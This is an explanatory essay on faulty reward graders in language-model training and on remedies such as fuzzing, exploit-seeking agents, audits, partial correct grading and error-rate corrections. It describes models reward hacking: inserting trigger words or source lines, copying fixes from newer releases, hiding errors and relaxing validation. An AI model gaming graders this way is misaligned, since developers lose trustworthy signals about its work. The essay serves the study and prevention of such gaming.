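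Instead of training a language model, Ray used a search program that repeatedly selected and altered answer templates. The program earned an average reward of 0.967 from the faulty arithmetic grader, but the stricter grader accepted only 15.4% of its answers. In a separate test, random queries found an exploit within two gradings in 94 of 100 trials. The pool of templates already contained exploits, so these speeds don't show how soon a model would discover one for itself.

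Fuzzing works well against the source-line error. A developer can take the reference report, change one figure, and check that the reward disappears. The altered report still contains the source line, so the developer can find the error without first suspecting that line. If the error is common, a small sample is enough. When a tenth of the graders have the faulty clause, testing 30 of them at random has a $1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%$ chance of finding at least one. To find an error in a single task out of 10,000, the developer would have to test nearly all of them.

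An altered reference can't reveal a trigger that the reference doesn't contain, such as the opening phrases that fooled language-model judges. Developers therefore also use agents that search for exploits. Reflection AI gives such an agent a catalogue of known tricks, tells it to earn the full reward with an inadequate solution, and removes every task where it succeeds. A second agent lists the task's requirements before it looks at the hidden tests, then tries to write incomplete solutions that pass them. Its exploits count only if a model in training could have found them without seeing the tests.

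*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the electronics company Xiaomi's report on its latest models, describes repeated rounds of this kind of attack. An agent searched the coding environments for leaks, and engineers closed the ones it found. Each round exposed further weaknesses, and the company continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit. Many of the exploits were new to the company, which hadn't seen them in earlier training. However, a final round without a successful exploit is less reassuring when the attacker is less capable. Given the same instructions, Rajan's stronger attacker fooled more than twice as many graders as the weaker one.

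The shortcuts that Xiaomi reports from its own training can be used in many projects. Instead of repairing a bug, the model installed a newer release of the software and copied the fix, or downloaded the corrected file from the project's website. Xiaomi cut off network access to these sources and removed later versions from each project's history. Such repairs can protect a whole pool of tasks at once because the flaw is in the shared setup, not in any one test. Similarly, Reflection AI found that graders were easy to manipulate when they ran in the model's own workspace, so it moved them to a separate one.

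### Looking at real attempts

A model's ordinary attempts can also expose a faulty grader. For each coding task, Xiaomi collects four attempts and gives them to an auditing agent together with the tests, the reference patch and the rewards. The auditor first works out what a correct solution requires, then judges each attempt and compares its verdict with the reward. The tests may be too weak if the auditor rejects a rewarded solution, or too strict if it accepts an unrewarded one. Xiaomi also runs the reference patch eight times to find tests whose results change from run to run.

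This audit works best when the attempts contain mistakes. Suppose half of the reports have a source line and 20% have correct figures. Each attempt then has a 40% chance of having the line but wrong figures, so the chance that at least one of four reveals the permissive clause is $1 - 0.6^4 \approx 87\%$. If 90% of reports are correct, that chance falls to about 19%. A developer who tests the tasks with a strong model could therefore miss a flaw that a weaker model would exploit in training. If every task has the flaw, a developer who collects the warnings from the whole pool will still see it in some attempts.

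Reflection AI does some of this collecting. When it found the same flaw throughout a batch of tasks, it broadened the definitions that its automated checks use. In one batch, the model was supposed to study a program only by running it, but could take the program file apart instead. The company also changed the prompts that generate tasks, so that later batches would be less likely to repeat such flaws.

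Reflection AI also removes questions whose stored answer, such as 0, 1 or π, is unusually frequent across all its mathematics and science tasks. This filter can work only on a whole pool of tasks. A question with the answer 0 may be sound on its own, but if thousands of questions have that answer, a model can earn rewards by guessing it, much as Tan's model did by returning zero.

It is hard to say how much these checks improve training. Reflection AI cut a pool of several million tasks to nearly one million, but it changed many other things about its model at the same time. Xiaomi compared training runs with and without one of its measures, a language model that reviews all the attempts in a group. The model sets the reward of a confirmed exploit to zero and shifts some of the advantage from poor passing solutions to better ones.

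Without the reviewer, the pass rate soon became hard to improve. The model also adopted similar bad habits in many tasks, such as hiding errors, relaxing validation and adding code for situations the task didn't mention. With the reviewer, the pass rate kept rising through step 52 and the patches stayed smaller. This supports reviewing answers during training, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of removing exploits from the effect of rewarding better code. Xiaomi also reports that confirmed exploits stayed below 2% of attempts in its main runs, though that count excludes any the reviewer missed.

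### Finding tasks that contradict each other

Most of the checks so far examine one task at a time, so a pair of tasks with opposite rules can pass them all. Stating the rule in the prompt can prevent such contradictions. Reflection AI found physics questions with a stored answer of 3.5 m/s where judges only sometimes accepted 3.51 m/s or 351 cm/s. A model that took gravity as 9.81 instead of 9.8 could also lose the reward even if its reasoning was sound. The company rewrote the questions to specify the units, the precision and any constants.

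A clearer prompt would also fix half of the source-line problem. If the prompt says that nothing may follow the last row of the table, a grader that rejects a closing source line is enforcing a legitimate instruction. But a clearer prompt doesn't help with graders that ignore wrong figures.

Another remedy is to avoid the chain of rewordings. In the security tasks that Xiaomi generates, a model must trigger a particular bug in a program. The pipeline takes the bug's type and location from an automatic crash report and uses them for both the task description and the grader. Xiaomi contrasts this with an older benchmark in which a language model wrote the descriptions, many of which were too vague or wrong. Because the description and the grader share a source, they can't contradict each other, though a mistake in the crash report would affect both.

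To find contradictions in an existing pool, a developer could submit the same set of test reports to every grader. The table shows what four reports would reveal if the source line is optional, as in the earlier calculation.

| Test report | Correct grader | Grader that accepts every source line | Grader that rejects every source line | Grader with a wrong stored total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right figures, source line | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
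| Right figures, no source line | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Wrong figures, source line | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Wrong figures, no source line | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Each fault produces a different pattern, and the share of graders with each pattern shows whether the errors favour one behaviour or conflict. For 10,000 tasks, this check takes 40,000 gradings, half as many as one training pass with eight answers per task. But the developer also needs the correct figures for every task from a source other than the grader, and for tasks harder than these reports, getting them may take the most work.

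### A correct grader for some of the training

Egashira and colleagues tested whether occasional use of a reliable grader is enough when a developer can't use it on every answer. In experiments with sums, they alternated between the flawed rule and a correct grader at fixed intervals.

For flaws that had caused a plateau, using the correct grader on one step in ten was mostly enough to keep accuracy rising, as in a delayed run. For the "python" trigger, which had caused a collapse, the same rate only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required using the correct grader on every second step. With 256 answers per step, a 500-step run would need the correct grader for 12,800 answers at the lower rate and 64,000 at the higher one.

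An estimate with the earlier formula for a trigger that fires only some of the time explains much of this difference. If the correct grader handles a share $g$ of the steps, the flaw pays on the remaining $1-g$. Answers with "python" are almost never correct, so the average value of the word is roughly

$$(1-g) - c_0$$

where $c_0$ is the share of ordinary answers that are correct. With the correct grader on one step in ten, the word pays until ordinary answers are right 90% of the time, about the level these models reach with error-free training. With the correct grader on every second step, it stops paying at 50%. The earlier runs in which the trigger worked for only half of the answers also avoided collapse.

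In most of these runs, the models still learned to include the trigger in nearly every answer, and the flawed rule kept accepting nearly everything. But Egashira and colleagues found that the models combined the trigger with correct working. The training steps that used the flawed rule then gave every answer the same reward and had no effect, so the models learned only from the steps that used the correct grader.

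The source line would probably behave the same way. If the line is optional, a correct grader neither rewards nor penalises it, so the occasional correct steps teach the model to get its figures right but don't remove the line. This also applies to a contradictory pool, where the training pressure on the line falls in proportion to the number of flawed steps but keeps its direction. Egashira and colleagues tested only errors that every task shared, so no direct evidence supports this prediction.

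### Corrections for a known error rate

A developer without a correct grader might still have an estimate of how often the existing one errs. Cai and colleagues use such estimates to adjust the training signal. They assume that the grader errs at random, accepting each wrong answer with probability $\rho_0$ and rejecting each right one with probability $\rho_1$.

Their backward correction replaces the reward with a number whose average equals the true reward. The requirement that right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0 leaves only one possible formula:

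$$\hat r = \frac{r - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0 - \rho_1}$$

If both error rates are 40%, an accepted answer gets +3 and a rejected one gets −2. A right answer then averages $0.6 \times 3 - 0.4 \times 2 = 1$, and a wrong one averages $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 2 = 0$. The averages are right, but the individual rewards are five times as far apart as before, so the method also magnifies the effect of chance mistakes.

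The forward correction instead changes the weight of each answer in the update, and needs only the false negative rate, $\rho_1$. Accepted answers get a weight of $\rho_1$ and rejected ones get $\rho_1 - 1$. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones have a negative average, so the expected update points the same way as it would with a correct grader. At the same error rates, the weights are only +0.4 and −0.6. Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved training on mathematics, with artificial errors and with those of real graders, and that the forward correction was more stable when errors were frequent.

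Even without correction, random errors leave the average update pointing the right way as long as $J$, the denominator in the formula, is positive. Egashira and colleagues therefore describe the backward correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. In GRPO, if one pair of error rates applies to a whole group and $J$ is positive, standardising the rewards cancels the correction's subtraction and division, so every advantage stays the same. The correction can then change the advantages only if it is applied after standardisation or uses different error rates for different answers.

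A trigger causes a bigger problem. Take the pool in which every grader accepts reports with a source line, and suppose that half of the reports have the line and a fifth have correct figures. The graders accept half of the wrong reports and reject no correct ones, so $\rho_0 = 0.5$, $\rho_1 = 0$ and $J = 0.5$. Before standardisation, the correction changes rewards of 1 and 0 to +1 and −1. A report with the line then gets +1 whether or not its figures are correct, and a report without it averages $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. The correction therefore doubles the advantage of including the line, from 0.8 to 1.6.

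In the evenly split contradictory pool, both error rates are 25%, $J$ is again 0.5, and the correction doubles the value of the line from 0.3 to 0.6. The two overall rates don't show which reports the graders misjudge, so a correction based only on them can't reduce the incentive to include the line. That would require separate error rates for reports with and without the line, and a developer who knew those could repair the clause instead.

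Cai and colleagues also describe an appeals mechanism, in which a small language model helps to estimate the false negative rate during training. This improved results further. Second opinions on rejected answers could expose graders that reject every report with a source line, but not graders that accept every such report, because accepted answers don't get a second opinion.

### What an audit adds

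The training record alone can't in general reveal which rewards were mistakes. Moya and colleagues prove this by comparing two possible cases in which a grader gives identical verdicts. Every answer it accepts is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. The training software receives the same prompts, answers and rewards in both cases, so it produces the same record, and no method that uses only this record can tell the cases apart.

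In the source-line example, the company wants only a named source in the first world, but also wants correct figures in the second. If every grader accepts every report with a source line, training proceeds identically in both worlds, so plotting the rewards, measuring the updates or running for longer cannot show which world is the actual one.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't solve the problem either. Moya and colleagues show that for any accepted answer and any method of labelling it from the training record, there is a case in which the label is wrong at least half the time. They also show that no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without making correct answers less likely, because an update that removes wrong answers in one possible world removes correct ones in another. Penalties that keep the model close to an earlier version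 of itself have the same limitation.

These results apply to graders that never reject a right answer, and to monitors that have no other information about correctness. A person who recalculates a total from the raw data adds such information. So does a language model that reads the task and judges the answer, which is why Xiaomi's reviewer can find exploits that the rewards don't show. But the model's judgement can also be wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake about the task as the grader may add very little.

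Moya and colleagues propose a correction based on audits, which determine whether individual accepted answers are correct. The correction adds a term to the training update that makes audited errors less likely and correct answers more likely. It works at a given point in training only if it is stronger than the pressure towards errors from the grader's reward. In experiments with simple decision problems and a language model, the grader's reward rose while correctness fell, and the correction reversed the trend even though it audited only some of the answers.

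Audits are most useful when tasks share an error. If half of the reports end with a source line and a fifth have correct figures, graders that accept every report with a source line accept 60% of reports. Two thirds of the accepted reports have wrong figures, and all of those end with a source line. An auditor who checked 30 accepted reports would expect to find about 20 errors with this shared feature, and could repair the clause for every task. The mistake in the March sales task is much harder to find this way, because checking the hospital report can't show that a row is missing from the sales data. For errors specific to one task, the 16-sample audit of each task described earlier is more useful, provided a stricter grader exists.

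### Varying the graders

A developer might try to make graders err independently so that their errors don't all push in the same direction. The simplest way is to have a language model write each grading clause in different words. Another is to have several judges vote on each answer. Both methods assume that different graders make different mistakes.

Language models used as judges often make correlated errors. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine judges were equivalent to only about two independent ones. A larger panel would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of equally correlated judges would be equivalent to only about 2.3.

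Giving reviewers different jobs may help more than adding votes. When Zhang and colleagues had one language model look for all kinds of defects in their generated websites, 70.4% of the tasks ended up feasible. A majority vote over five answers from one model raised this to 79.6%. Their own system, which checks links, content, consistency and feasibility separately, reached 94.8% in about half the time the five votes took. Its repair method is also more elaborate, so the specialised checks may not account for the whole difference.

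Xiaomi compares repeated verdicts from one judge, and verdicts from different judges, to find ambiguous criteria. But it notes that consistent verdicts don't show that a criterion measures the right thing, so a reviewing model also examines real attempts at the task and revises rules that are too strict or too lenient.

If a model misunderstood the specification, rewording its graders will probably repeat the misunderstanding in different words, so thousands of graders could still accept any report that has a source line. Each rewording can also change the meaning, as in the paraphrase studies, so some graders may penalise what others reward.

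Suppose all the graders accept the source line at first, and a fifth of reports have correct figures. The line is then worth 0.8 in reward. If careless rewording makes 20% of the graders reject every source line, the value falls only to $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The model still has a strong incentive to include the line, and a fifth of the tasks now also reject good reports. Rewording would have to reverse 80% of the graders to remove the incentive completely. Even then, the incentive would not stay at zero, because the value of the line changes as the model gets more figures right.

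A model that distinguishes the different wordings could also learn a separate behavior for each, in which case the errors would not cancel. Errors are more likely to differ usefully if the graders rely on different evidence. For example, one grader could recalculate the figures from the raw data while another checks the report against the original specification.

Sharing one grader across tasks also has advantages. A mistake in a copied clause affects every task, but a developer can fuzz the clause thoroughly and repair every task with one change. If thousands of clauses are written separately, each needs its own test. For something as simple as a source line, a single carefully tested function is probably safer than many rewordings, as long as each task has its own independently checked figures.

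| Remedy | Shared error | Contradictory errors | Task-specific error | Tested in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the reference solution | Misses permissive clauses | Misses them if the reference changes with the grader | Finds some wrong refusals | Used, but not tested separately |
| Repairing infeasible tasks | Misses permissive clauses | Fixes conflicts within one website | Finds impossible tasks | Yes, with a small web model |
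| Fuzzing graders | Finds it with few tests if it is common | Finds them if all graders get the same test answers | Requires a test of nearly every task | No, only with search programs |
| Exploit-seeking agents | Finds flaws within the attacker's ability | Finds permissive tasks, not the conflict itself | Finds permissive tasks | Used, but not tested separately |
| Correct grader on some steps | Limits the damage, but the habit usually stays | Untested | Untested | Yes, on sums |
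| Correction for known error rates | Can strengthen the habit | Can strengthen the habit | Overall rates don't identify the task | Yes, on mathematics |
| Audits of accepted answers | A small sample can reveal it | Reveal wrong rewards, not wrong refusals | Reveal it only in audited tasks | Yes, in small experiments |
| Rewording the graders | Probably keeps it | Can add more | Can add more | No |
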